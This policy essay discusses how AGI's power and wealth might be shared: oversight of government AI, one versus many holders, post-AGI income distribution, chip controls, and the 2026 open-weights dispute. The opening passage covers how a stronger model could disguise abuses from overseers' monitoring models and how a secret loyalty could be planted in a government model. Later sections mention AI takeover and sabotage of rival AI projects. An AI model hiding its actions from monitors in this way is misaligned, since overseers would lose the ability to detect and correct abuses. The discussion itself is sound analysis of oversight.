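Overseers with enough compute to check only 1% of decisions will almost certainly discover a campaign against 1,000 people. They will probably miss one against ten, and ten may be enough if they are judges, generals or editors. More compute would fix this. It would help much less if the government's better model disguised abuses so well that the overseers' model detected only one in 1,000. The overseers would then need a model about as good as the government's, or rules that made the government's AI record its instructions in a form that it couldn't alter.

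All these figures hold only if the overseers can choose which records they see. If the government chooses, it can withhold the important ones, and no model will find them. So an auditor with an old model and access to the archive may be a stronger check on the government than a citizen with an excellent model but no right to information.

A judge who finds an abuse of power still needs police to carry out the judgment. If the police are AI systems that obey only the president, giving the judge better AI won't get the judgment enforced. The systems that use force would have to obey court orders too, and someone outside the executive would have to be able to check that they do.

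If the public can use the same model as the government, outsiders might also find a secret loyalty in it. Barak points out that closed environments offer more opportunities for silent failures than a service that millions of people use and outsiders can study. But plotters could put the loyalty only in the government's version, so auditors would also have to compare the two versions' weights.

### The case for one holder

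Several holders of AGI are not necessarily safer than one. If its tests reveal a danger, a single project can stop without a Western rival overtaking it. Inspectors have only one organisation to examine, and legislators know whom to question. Forethought accepts that a single project's weights would probably be harder to steal, but adds that thieves would also try harder to steal them.

A contest among many holders may also end with one in control. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. If capability doubles every year, a project with a three-month lead is 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival, and the others can probably resist it together. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the project eight times as capable, and they may not be able to. Merging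 projects adds less to the concentration of power if the leader would have dominated anyway. Armed rivals could also go to war before any of them dominates. In Barak's sketch of a future gone wrong, the United States and China build AI in secret until one of them believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike.

If there are more holders of AGI, more people might try to seize power, but more could also resist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single holder has a 10% chance of trying and a 90% chance of succeeding if it tries. The risk of a successful seizure is then 9%. Now suppose there are five independent holders, each also with a 10% chance of trying. If the others can limit each attempt to a 10% chance of success, the total risk is 4.9%. If they can limit it only to 20%, the total risk is 9.6%. In this example, five holders are safer than one if each attempt has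 less than about a 19% chance of success.

This works only if the five are independent. Companies that all obey the same government would not resist it, and in June Anthropic complied with the government's order within five hours. Five such companies might be little better than one against a president who wanted to stay in office illegally, though they would still check each other's leaders.

The best argument for a single holder of AGI, that others could hold it accountable, works only if they can force it to obey. Forethought asks what would stop a centralised project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power. The surveillance needed to prevent anyone else from building AGI would add to that power. A legislature that wanted one accountable project would therefore have to put the project's chips, electricity and money under the control of separate bodies before the project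 had AGI, while it still needed them.

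## Whether access to AGI brings people a share of the wealth

A holder of AGI may keep most of the income the AGI earns, even if the holder never tries to seize power. "Sharing AGI" can mean using it to make goods cheap for everyone, letting everyone use it, or giving everyone a stake in the assets that earn income. A country could have any one of these without the other two.

### Abundance without access

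AGI can produce abundance even if the public can't use it. A company that kept its AGI in-house could have it design drugs and run factories, then sell the drugs and goods. People would benefit from these products just as patients benefit from a vaccine without knowing how to make it. If only trusted researchers and engineers used AGI, the world might get most of the cheap medicine and goods with much less risk of misuse.

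The owners could also afford to be generous. If world output grew a hundredfold and they gave away 1% of it, the gift would equal everything the world produces today.

But nothing would oblige the owners of AGI to share their wealth. Companies now sell cheaply because rivals undercut them and because customers have wages to spend. A sole owner of AGI would have no rivals, and people without wages would make poor customers. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) suggests that much of the economy could then bypass ordinary consumers. Companies would sell energy, land and machines to one another, and production would serve the owners' goals, such as colonising Mars or securing their position. Drago and Laine add that greed and competition between states have no natural stopping point, so nobody can count on the owners to give away even 1%.

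This reply is weaker for medicine than for most goods. Once somebody publishes a drug's design, other manufacturers can keep using it, so a single generous act could help people for decades. Food and housing take land and energy every year, so the owners of the land and energy would have to keep being generous.

### Why access alone may not pay

Suppose a translator charges $500 for a long contract, and an AGI can do the job with $2 of computing. The first translator to get access can charge $400 and keep nearly all of it. Once everybody has access, translators undercut one another until the price is little more than $2, most of which goes to the owners of the chips, the power station and the land. The translator can still use AGI but earns almost nothing from it, and most of the benefit goes to the customer, who saves nearly $500.

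*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a similar result in a model of a whole economy, where either a person or a certain amount of compute can do each kind of work. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Energy, food and science are likely examples. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, may be supplementary, meaning growth can continue without more of it. As compute grows, AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work.

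From then on, a person's wage depends on how much compute their work saves. If replacing an accountant for a year takes compute that would earn $8,000 elsewhere, an accountant will earn about $8,000 a year. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but they will earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, because otherwise AI would take over the work.

Suppose AI can do every kind of work and all of it is a bottleneck. If $Q$ is the world's stock of compute and $H$ is the compute needed to replicate everything people do, then in the long run

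$$\text{labour's share of income}=\frac{H}{Q+H}$$

As $Q$ grows, the share falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, which puts $H$ for 8 billion people between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. The world's AI chips could perform about 10²² operations per second in 2025, according to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025). If that capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated in November, it would match all human brains in roughly 9 to 14 years, and labour's share would then be one half and falling. If AI needs less compute than a brain to do the same work, this would happen sooner.

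Wages can still rise while labour's share falls. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If workers earned less in total with AGI, a group of them could set up a zone without it, produce what they used to, and earn their old wages. The proof fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because its members would have to outbid the AGI economy for those inputs. The proof also covers only total wages, so translators could lose 90% of theirs while nurses gained.

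Physical work may hold its value longer than mental work. Mathematics has been easier for computers than walking or handling objects, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox, so replacing a plumber may take far more compute than replacing an accountant. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* shows that if the difference in compute is large enough, people keep the physical bottleneck work for a long time and earn a meaningful share of income from it. That share lasts forever only if compute stops growing or machines can never do the work.

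### A household that loses most of its wage

Cheap goods can help a household only up to a point. In an invented example, a household earns $60,000 a year and spends all of it. AGI then cuts its wage by 90% and cuts prices by 90% on goods that make up 60% of its spending.

| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services that AGI makes cheap | $36,000 | $3,600 |
| Everything else, such as rent | $24,000 | $24,000 |
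| Cost of the old basket | $60,000 | $27,600 |
| Wage | $60,000 | $6,000 |

The household needs $21,600 a year from ownership or transfers just to stand still. More generally, if its wage falls by a share $w$, and prices fall by a share $d$ on a share $s$ of its spending, the gap is

$$\$60{,}000\times(w-sd)$$

Making the cheap goods even cheaper hardly helps. If they were free, the household would still be $18,000 short. Lowering the prices of more things helps much more. If prices fell by 90% on 80% of the household's spending, the gap would be $10,800, and if they fell by 90% on everything, it would disappear. Rent could also go up, because robot factories and solar farms need land. If rent and everything else that hadn't become cheaper rose in price by half, the gap would be $33,600.

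Free use of AGI wouldn't close the gap either. It would replace lawyers and tutors, but the lower prices in the example already include that saving, and AGI can't make the household's landlord accept less rent.

Owning capital could close the gap. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, the household would need $432,000 of it.

### Who owns the capital

Most households have far less than that. According to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The essay also gives Gini coefficients, the usual measure of inequality, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

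The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A cheap house isn't used to make chips or robots, so automation adds little to its value. The companies that gain most may be private start-ups, which ordinary savers can't invest in. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

In the past, inequality from piling up capital corrected itself. A worker with two hands has little use for a second hammer, so as the rich built up more capital, each unit earned less and workers' wages rose. Trammell and Patel argue that this correction will stop once robots can use the hammers. Small differences in returns would then compound without limit. A fortune that earns 10% a year grows 117-fold in 50 years, while savings that earn 7% grow 29-fold. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital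 would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that labour's share of income may fall but doubts that it will reach zero. It could reach zero if machines were perfect substitutes for people at everything. Otherwise, capital would have to grow without limit, and for that its return would have to stay permanently above what savers demand. Savers want perhaps 3% to 5% a year for waiting, plus enough to replace equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. Fast progress in AI makes chips obsolete sooner, which raises the return that savers demand. Capital's share might therefore stop at 60% or 70%. Albrecht also argues that, as long as production still needs workers, a tax on capital will reduce investment and therefore wages.

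The two sides are partly describing different periods. Albrecht's warning about taxes applies to a transition in which most people still earn wages, while the tax in the essay makes most sense once they don't. But a government that waited until then might face owners too powerful to tax. Albrecht's point about labour's share is also compatible with rising wages. If the share fell from 60% to 30% while output grew tenfold, total wages would be five times as high.

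### The intelligence curse

A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to build schools and roads and to keep people healthy. Companies treat workers well when they need their skills. Drago and Laine predict that AGI would remove these incentives because governments and companies would no longer need people's work. They call the result the intelligence curse.

The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A ruler whose money comes from these resources doesn't need educated taxpayers. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet in 2024 nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day.

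The curse doesn't affect every such country. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and a small group around the president kept the oil money. Norway did best, with a sovereign wealth fund that holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. At a 5% return, two people's shares would earn $30,000 a year, more than enough for the household in the example. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil.

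Drago and Laine expect AGI to be worse than oil. Oil states still need people to run the industry, the army and the civil service, and they have a reason to diversify because the oil will run out. Neither would be true of AGI. Oman's ruler may have been generous partly because he feared a revolt, but a state with AI surveillance and autonomous drones would have less to fear. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

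### Avert, diffuse, democratise

Drago and Laine's programme for preventing the curse has three parts. The first is to avert catastrophes with defensive technology, such as screening of DNA orders and more secure software. This would save lives and remove the best argument for tightly restricting access to AGI. They think such restriction is the most likely way to bring about the curse.

The second part is to diffuse AI widely. In the short term, developers would build tools that make workers more productive without replacing them, so that states and companies still need people. In the longer term, everyone would have AI agents that act on their user's judgement and local knowledge and earn income for that user. Cheap chips and open models would help people run such agents themselves. The third part is to democratise institutions, for example by fighting corruption and speeding up courts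 and legislatures, so that governments keep serving voters they no longer need as workers.

The long-term plan for diffusion faces the translator's problem. If everybody has an equally good agent, the agent's work sells for little more than the cost of its compute. A person would profit only if their agent had something scarce, such as private data, knowledge of a particular town or its own chips. Local knowledge might support many people, but nobody has shown that it could support most. In the long run the plan therefore depends more on ownership than on access. Drago and Laine include a public fund with stakes in automated companies as a backup, and they admit that tools for workers will only delay the problem.

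Readers on the forum LessWrong raised several objections to *The Intelligence Curse*. One reader pointed out that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything about good government. The authors answered with research by the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl and others, which finds that the source of a state's money shapes its institutions. This research supports the proposed mechanism, but Oman shows that the source of money doesn't decide the outcome.

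The same reader argued that AI able to do every job would already be dangerous enough to kill us, so unemployment is the wrong thing to worry about. The authors replied that if we avoid that disaster, we will still have to deal with the incentives. Another reader thought that a coup or AI propaganda would do its damage long before slow economic pressures did. This is a good point about timing, but the two dangers are connected, because a coup is easier once the plotters no longer need other people's work.

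Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think the worry may be "too fatalistic". Every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly. The rich also have a reason to pay taxes, because those taxes fund the courts that make other rich people pay theirs. The comparison with the elderly is reassuring about democracies, though most workers have a stake in those transfers because they expect to be old one day and have relatives who already are. After AGI, almost everybody would need transfers, and voters would probably insist on them, as Barak expects, as long as democracy survived.

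### Income or capital

Trammell and Ho sort the main proposals for sharing AGI's gains by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income. The table lists them from least control to most.

| Proposal | What people get | How they control the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | They don't |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | They vote for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
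| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder for them |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with dividends | They vote as shareholders themselves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Their own machines or buildings | They can direct, shut down or even destroy them |

Philanthropy could in theory last if robot owners made a yearly gift to the public a condition of cooperating with one another. But a shock or a renegotiation among the owners could end the gifts, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such an arrangement.

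A universal basic income is the best-known option. A cheque for $21,600 a year would let the household in the example maintain its financial position, and the government might ban borrowing against future cheques so that nobody could sell theirs. The household would depend on the government to keep paying and on companies to keep obeying the government. A company that moved abroad might escape the tax that funds the cheques altogether.

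A sovereign wealth fund reduces that risk because a shareholder gets dividends wherever the company moves. Alaska's fund pays citizens in cash, while Norway's pays for public services. The state still controls the money, so a corrupt government could take it.

Under universal basic capital, people own capital directly instead of through the state. The government gives them shares, perhaps in an index fund or in AI companies, and may restrict how much they can sell. Without a restriction, a household could sell its shares to pay a debt and be left with none. People's control over the companies depends on the kind of share, because some carry no vote. Trammell and Ho note that a democratic fund voting one large block of shares may influence companies more than millions of small shareholders do.

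Kill switches would be the most extreme form of control. If robots did all the work, people couldn't strike, but they could switch off their own machines. Trammell and Ho concede that the idea may sound cartoonish and that doing it badly would be immensely dangerous. A hacker who took over the switches could shut down a country, and today's software is far from secure enough to prevent that.

Under universal basic services, the government would provide necessities, including food and housing, for free. This could protect households from rising rents better than a fixed cheque would, but it would give people less choice about what they receive and no control over the capital.

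Giving people shares has advantages over giving them cash to invest if they choose. Some people would save too little or invest badly. Wide ownership may also protect people who own nothing, because concentrated capital can buy political influence or, in a world of autonomous drones, an army. A large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers and can buy into private companies that are closed to them. That access is a strong advantage if private companies earn most of AGI's profits.

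Restrepo mentions another form of public ownership, which is to treat compute like land or a natural resource and share what it earns. This would target the input that earns most of the income in his model. It would also be easier to set up before AGI makes the owners of compute much richer.

### What cheaper models change

Open weights and competition have already made AI cheaper. In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable cost roughly 50 times as much per token (a short piece of text) as DeepSeek's open V4, according to Semafor's *AI price war begins*. Some customers cut their bills by up to 95% by using expensive models only for hard tasks and open ones for the rest.

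On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. The Indian Express' *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models* reports that OpenAI also cut the price of its mid-tier Terra model by 20% but left the price of its flagship, Sol, unchanged. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that without the cut, Luna would have offered less quality for the money than DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI attributed the cuts partly to its own efficiency gains. But competition probably mattered a good deal too, because the biggest cut came at the cheap end of OpenAI's range, where open models compete most directly.

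Anthropic dropped a planned price rise for its Sonnet 5 model. Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* cites an index by the firm Silicon Data showing that customers' costs for the leading American companies' models had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July. In September, speakers at a business conference said open models and cheaper releases had helped keep their AI costs under control (The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*). In October, DeepSeek and the Chinese developer MiniMax cut their prices again as new American open models came out, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

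The Indian Express notes, however, that the cost of completing a task has been rising even as tokens get cheaper. A model with pricier tokens can also cost as little per task as an open one if it needs fewer attempts. In tests that Realtid describes, Anthropic's Opus 5 on a medium setting matched Kimi K3 on its highest setting, at about the same cost per task.

Lower prices help everybody who buys AI or the things it makes, but they mostly move income from one group of owners to another. Suppose customers pay $100 for AI services, of which $10 covers chips and power and $90 goes to the developer. If competition cuts the price by 88% and customers buy ten times as much, they pay $120, of which $100 goes to the owners of chips and power stations and $20 to the developer. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted in Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, also expects thinner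 margins on models to benefit power, chip and cloud companies.

That shift has some value, because no single developer can charge monopoly prices across the economy if others offer a similar model, and small savers can buy shares in a listed chip maker more easily than in a private AI company. But publishing a model's weights doesn't give anyone chips or shares. People who owned nothing still own nothing after the release, though everything AI does for them may cost less.

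### Poorer countries

Workers in poorer countries could lose more. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and know-how made their underused labour much more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this, since investors would no longer have a reason to seek out low-wage workers. Countries' relative incomes would then stay roughly in proportion to their starting capital. Countries with natural resources that an automated economy needs might still catch up.

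Suppose a country earns $1 billion a year from call centres that serve foreign companies, and AGI can do the same work for $50 million of computing in the companies' own countries. The companies save $950 million a year by switching. The call centres' country may get excellent AI advice for its hospitals and schools for very little, but it has $1 billion a year less to pay for imported medicine and fuel.

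Kalash expects dependence on foreign AGI to extend to health care, research and even national security. The countries that supply it would have the kind of leverage oil exporters had in the twentieth century, but over more areas of life. Open weights offer some protection, because a foreign order like the one on Fable can't switch off a model that a hospital runs on its own machines. But the hospital would still have to buy most of its chips abroad.

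Most of the proposals for sharing wealth also cover only people within one country. American voters may choose a basic income for Americans, but they have little reason to extend it to people abroad, who can't vote in American elections. A poorer country could set up a fund to buy shares in foreign companies, which would be the most direct way to get a claim on profits it can't tax. But the countries that most need such a fund have the least money to put in it. They would need donated shares or low-interest loans, and the shares would cost less before AGI than after it.

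### Unrest, war and jobs

People who lose their wages and get nothing in return have good reason to be angry, and they could no longer apply pressure by striking. They could still vote, but where votes don't count, they may think their only option is to revolt while the army still consists of people. Rulers might buy them off, as some Gulf monarchies have done, or build an automated army to suppress them.

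Unequal gains could also lead to conflict between countries. Kalash warns of conflict over computing resources and supply chains. If a few data centres earned much of the world's income, they would be tempting targets for sabotage. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might attack before its rival became too strong, or race to build AGI with few precautions. A reliable share of the gains would give it less reason to do either.

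The speed of the change also matters. Restrepo describes two kinds of transition. If compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually, total wages rise, and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and progress is limited by algorithms, each breakthrough can wipe out a kind of job at once. Some workers' wages would suddenly drop, while workers whose jobs AI couldn't yet do would earn a large premium.

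Companies' behaviour in 2026 looks more like the first kind. Realtid reports that they are limiting their use of AI or switching to cheaper models to save money, and compute is still scarce. An employer that rations AI can't yet replace every worker whose job AI could do. But this may protect workers only briefly, because a better algorithm could, within months, cut the compute a job needs.

Unemployment may also be a late sign of trouble. Drago and Laine forecast in 2025 that large companies would first hire fewer junior office workers, because they can do that without firing anyone. Layoffs would follow, perhaps in a recession, and then move up through management. They imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. If they are right, graduates looking for a first job will suffer first, and a country could lose much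 of its entry-level hiring before unemployment rose significantly. Wages still make up most of national income in rich countries, where capital's share has historically been between 20% and 40%. Governments therefore still have most of their usual tax base while they decide how to share the wealth from AGI.

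## What it would take to stop AGI from spreading

If AGI spread slowly or only to a few holders, governments would have longer to build defences and decide how to share the wealth. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out a programme for keeping dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They don't expect to keep advanced AI from China or other great powers, and rely instead on deterrence, a separate part of the strategy.

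### Chips, secrets and safeguards

The programme has three parts. The first, compute security, would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also work out their location by timing signals to known landmarks. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that gets a reply from a landmark within that time must be within 150 kilometres of it. A chip that left its permitted country, or failed to renew its permission to run, would switch itself off.

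The second part, information security, protects model weights and research ideas through background checks, tighter access controls and programmes to spot disloyal employees. Hendrycks and colleagues want enough security to stop terrorists and employees who would leak a model on principle, but they think stopping the best intelligence services is implausible. Security that tight could take years to build, and it would drive away many of the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. They also suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

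The third part, AI security, covers safeguards on models that the public can use. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check identities so that virologists could get more access than unverified users. Governments would test the safeguards, and a developer would be presumed partly liable if somebody used its model to cause great harm.

| Measure | What it blocks | What gets past it |
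|---|---|---|
| Chip licences and tracking | Large purchases and smuggling by rogue actors | Small clusters and chips sold before tracking began |
| Information security | Theft by criminals and leaks by employees | Theft by great powers, independent rediscovery and deliberate publication |
| Safeguards on hosted models | Most harmful requests | Anything done with downloaded weights |
| Deterrence | An open bid for dominance by a great power | Terrorists, and projects too small or secret to detect |

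The first three measures reinforce one another only while a model stays closed. Once its developer publishes the weights, only the first, chip controls, still applies, and it can do little to stop someone who needs a few machines for an afternoon.

Another approach is deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of it that they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state seemed close to an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might corrupt the training data, hack the data centre's cooling system or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A state that expected sabotage would not try to build the system. The paper argues that great powers are already in this position, because large data centres are easy to find and very hard to protect.

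### What made nuclear controls work

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Bostrom notes that only nine have them today, partly because of treaties and controls.

The physical properties of bomb material made nuclear controls much easier to enforce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly what a first bomb requires. Making either takes large, specialised plants that few countries have. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs typically use about 90%, so inspectors can take a sample and check whether a plant is enriching uranium beyond what those reactors need. They also compare a country's records with the material they find, seal containers and install cameras. These checks can miss sites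 that a country hasn't declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and the IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared ones.

Advanced chips resemble uranium in some ways. They are physical objects, they come from very few factories, and the large data centres that house them are visible from space. Hendrycks and colleagues also see a precedent for cooperation between rivals in the Nunn-Lugar programme. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure Russian nuclear and chemical material, because neither country wanted terrorists to get it. China might track its own chips for the same reason.

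But AI lacks three features that made nuclear controls effective. First, plutonium can't be copied, but model weights can, so a single thief can supply the whole world. Second, AI has no equivalent of enrichment levels. A hospital and a bomb-maker can use the same chips and often the same model, so an inspector can't tell them apart by examining the equipment. Third, the amount of material needed for a bomb hardly changes, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

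There are also so many chips that losing track of even a small share would matter. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99% of them. The missing 100,000 would be enough for more than 1,500 separate installations of Kimi K3, at 64 chips each. But if those chips were scattered, it would be hard to train a frontier model on them. Chip tracking is therefore much better at limiting who can build the most advanced AI than at limiting who can run an existing model.

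### Trading access for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is also a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

An AI treaty could offer something similar. Countries that agreed not to build or publish dangerous models would get cheap use of AGI or a share of its profits. This might work better than the nuclear version in one respect, because a country can use a hosted AGI for its hospitals without getting the weights. Peaceful reactors, by contrast, can bring a country closer to a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

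For the same reason, it could lose the service overnight, as foreign users of Fable did in June. The falling cost of AI also weakens the bargain. Suppose building its own AGI would bring a country $100 billion in benefits and cost $60 billion, a net gain of $40 billion. A foreign supplier offers a service worth $70 billion, and the country sees a one-in-five chance of losing it, so it values the offer at $56 billion and accepts. If the cost of building an equivalent AGI falls sixfold a year, it will be about $1.7 billion after two years. The country's net gain from building would then exceed $98 billion, so it would turn down the old offer. The supplier would have to add something the country couldn't build cheaply, such as use of the newest model or shares in the companies that own it.

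A treaty can also preserve an unequal balance of power. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak points out that the nuclear treaty entrenched the powers that had tested weapons before it, and that a pause in AI could do the same for today's leading developers. He accepts that the nuclear treaty was worthwhile despite this, but warns that AI differs because it has so many peaceful uses. Countries that expect AGI to determine their wealth would probably demand much more for forgoing it than they did for giving up the bomb.

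### Toner's objection

Toner argues, partly in reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, that controls on a fixed capability become more invasive and less effective each year. Toner says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

Inspections would quickly become harder as training a dangerous model took fewer chips. Suppose it takes 100,000 chips now and the number needed falls sixfold each year. It would take about 2,800 chips after two years, 77 after four and 13 after five. Inspectors who began with a few dozen huge data centres would end up checking small offices, and would still miss many of them. As Toner says, export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics chips in a basement.

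Toner is more hopeful about controls on the most advanced models. Export controls could limit how many developers can train them, and chips that report their location might help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that non-proliferation "is not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Toner reads them as wanting to stop the spread of dangerous AI indefinitely, but the two sides are closer than that, though Toner puts far more weight on what happens during the delay.

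Toner also suspects that many supporters of non-proliferation worry at least as much about an AI takeover as about terrorists, and would be content to delay open releases by a year or two. They talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. But that threat has no end date, so their argument seems to call for permanent controls. If they want only a temporary delay, they would do better to say so, because people will accept rules for two years that they would reject as permanent.

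### Bostrom's remedies

A temporary delay is not enough if nobody can build a defence. Bostrom argues that if an invention let almost anyone kill hundreds of millions of people, civilisation could generally protect itself only with "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and in some cases would need it before the invention appeared. He calls this preventive policing. The second remedy, stronger global governance, would deal with dangers from states, such as an arms race in which whoever strikes first wins. It would also keep one country from becoming a haven for work banned everywhere else.

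Milder measures could protect against particular dangers. Bostrom suggests background checks for some laboratory staff. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA-making machine.

Bostrom acknowledges that the full remedies could be very bad. Even the optimistic version of his story about easily made nuclear bombs includes paid informants, frequent police raids on homes and execution on the spot for possessing banned materials. He also warns that building the means of totalitarian control is risky even if nobody intends to use them. He concludes only that the possibility of an invention as dangerous as those bombs should count when we weigh surveillance and world government, not that the world should build such means of control.

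False alarms would be another problem. Suppose 10,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning mass murder, and a surveillance system detects 99% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 9,900 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 800 for each plotter. AGI might make the system more accurate and would make it cheaper to run, but whoever ran it would also have an excellent tool for finding political opponents. If a world government became oppressive, no rival could restrain it, and its critics would have no foreign country to flee to.

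### The open-weights dispute of 2026

Governments have so far considered much milder measures. After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, some US officials considered barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft published on July 24, urges them to avoid "premature restrictions". It concedes that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that rules should respond to demonstrated harms. It also asks for more compute for start-ups and universities, and for action that targets unlawful distillation without restricting ordinary distillation.

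Anthropic's refusal to sign led David Sacks and others to accuse it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says a ban on their use by American companies would not reach terrorists and hackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

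Anthropic proposes three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and should crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China can't build better models than America without American chips.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which helps Chinese developers make up for a shortage of chips.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Amodei says the tests would need to be global, and thinks China might agree because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too.

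The first two measures would also slow Anthropic's cheapest competitors, so Sacks's suspicion has some basis. The third would bind Anthropic too, but it comes closer to a ban than Amodei's reply implies, because an open model that failed the tests could not be published. Still, a rule that stops only models shown to be dangerous is easier to justify than one that stops models for being open or Chinese.

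The US government chose not to test open models before release. Its testing programme is based on the White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order required the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified test of hacking skill, set a threshold for "covered" models and design a voluntary framework for developers. Officials described that framework privately to AI companies on August 4.

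The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cites people familiar with the meeting, who said the framework exempted Chinese open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that American open-weight models were also exempt and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that the government might still review an open-weight model if its abilities jumped.

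Exempting Chinese models makes some sense, because Washington can't make Moonshot submit a model to a voluntary programme. CAISI can test the weights once they are public, but by then the result can't change who has them. Exempting American open models is harder to defend. If someone finds a danger after release, a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open one, so testing before release matters more for open models. The best defence of the exemption is that a closed model with similar abilities has usually been tested some months earlier. Those tests may reveal the danger, but they can't show how the open model will behave once people have removed its safeguards.

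China's government has promoted open models. President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference on July 17 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (quoted in Rogin and Frankel, *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*). Fortune (2026) observed that Xi was making the same case for openness as the American letter. But The Wire China notes that Xi also warned about AI's advance in the same speech, and suggests that China may now need to limit open models.

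In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee call open release a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If those reports are right, China's support for openness may last only while its companies are behind and need to win customers.

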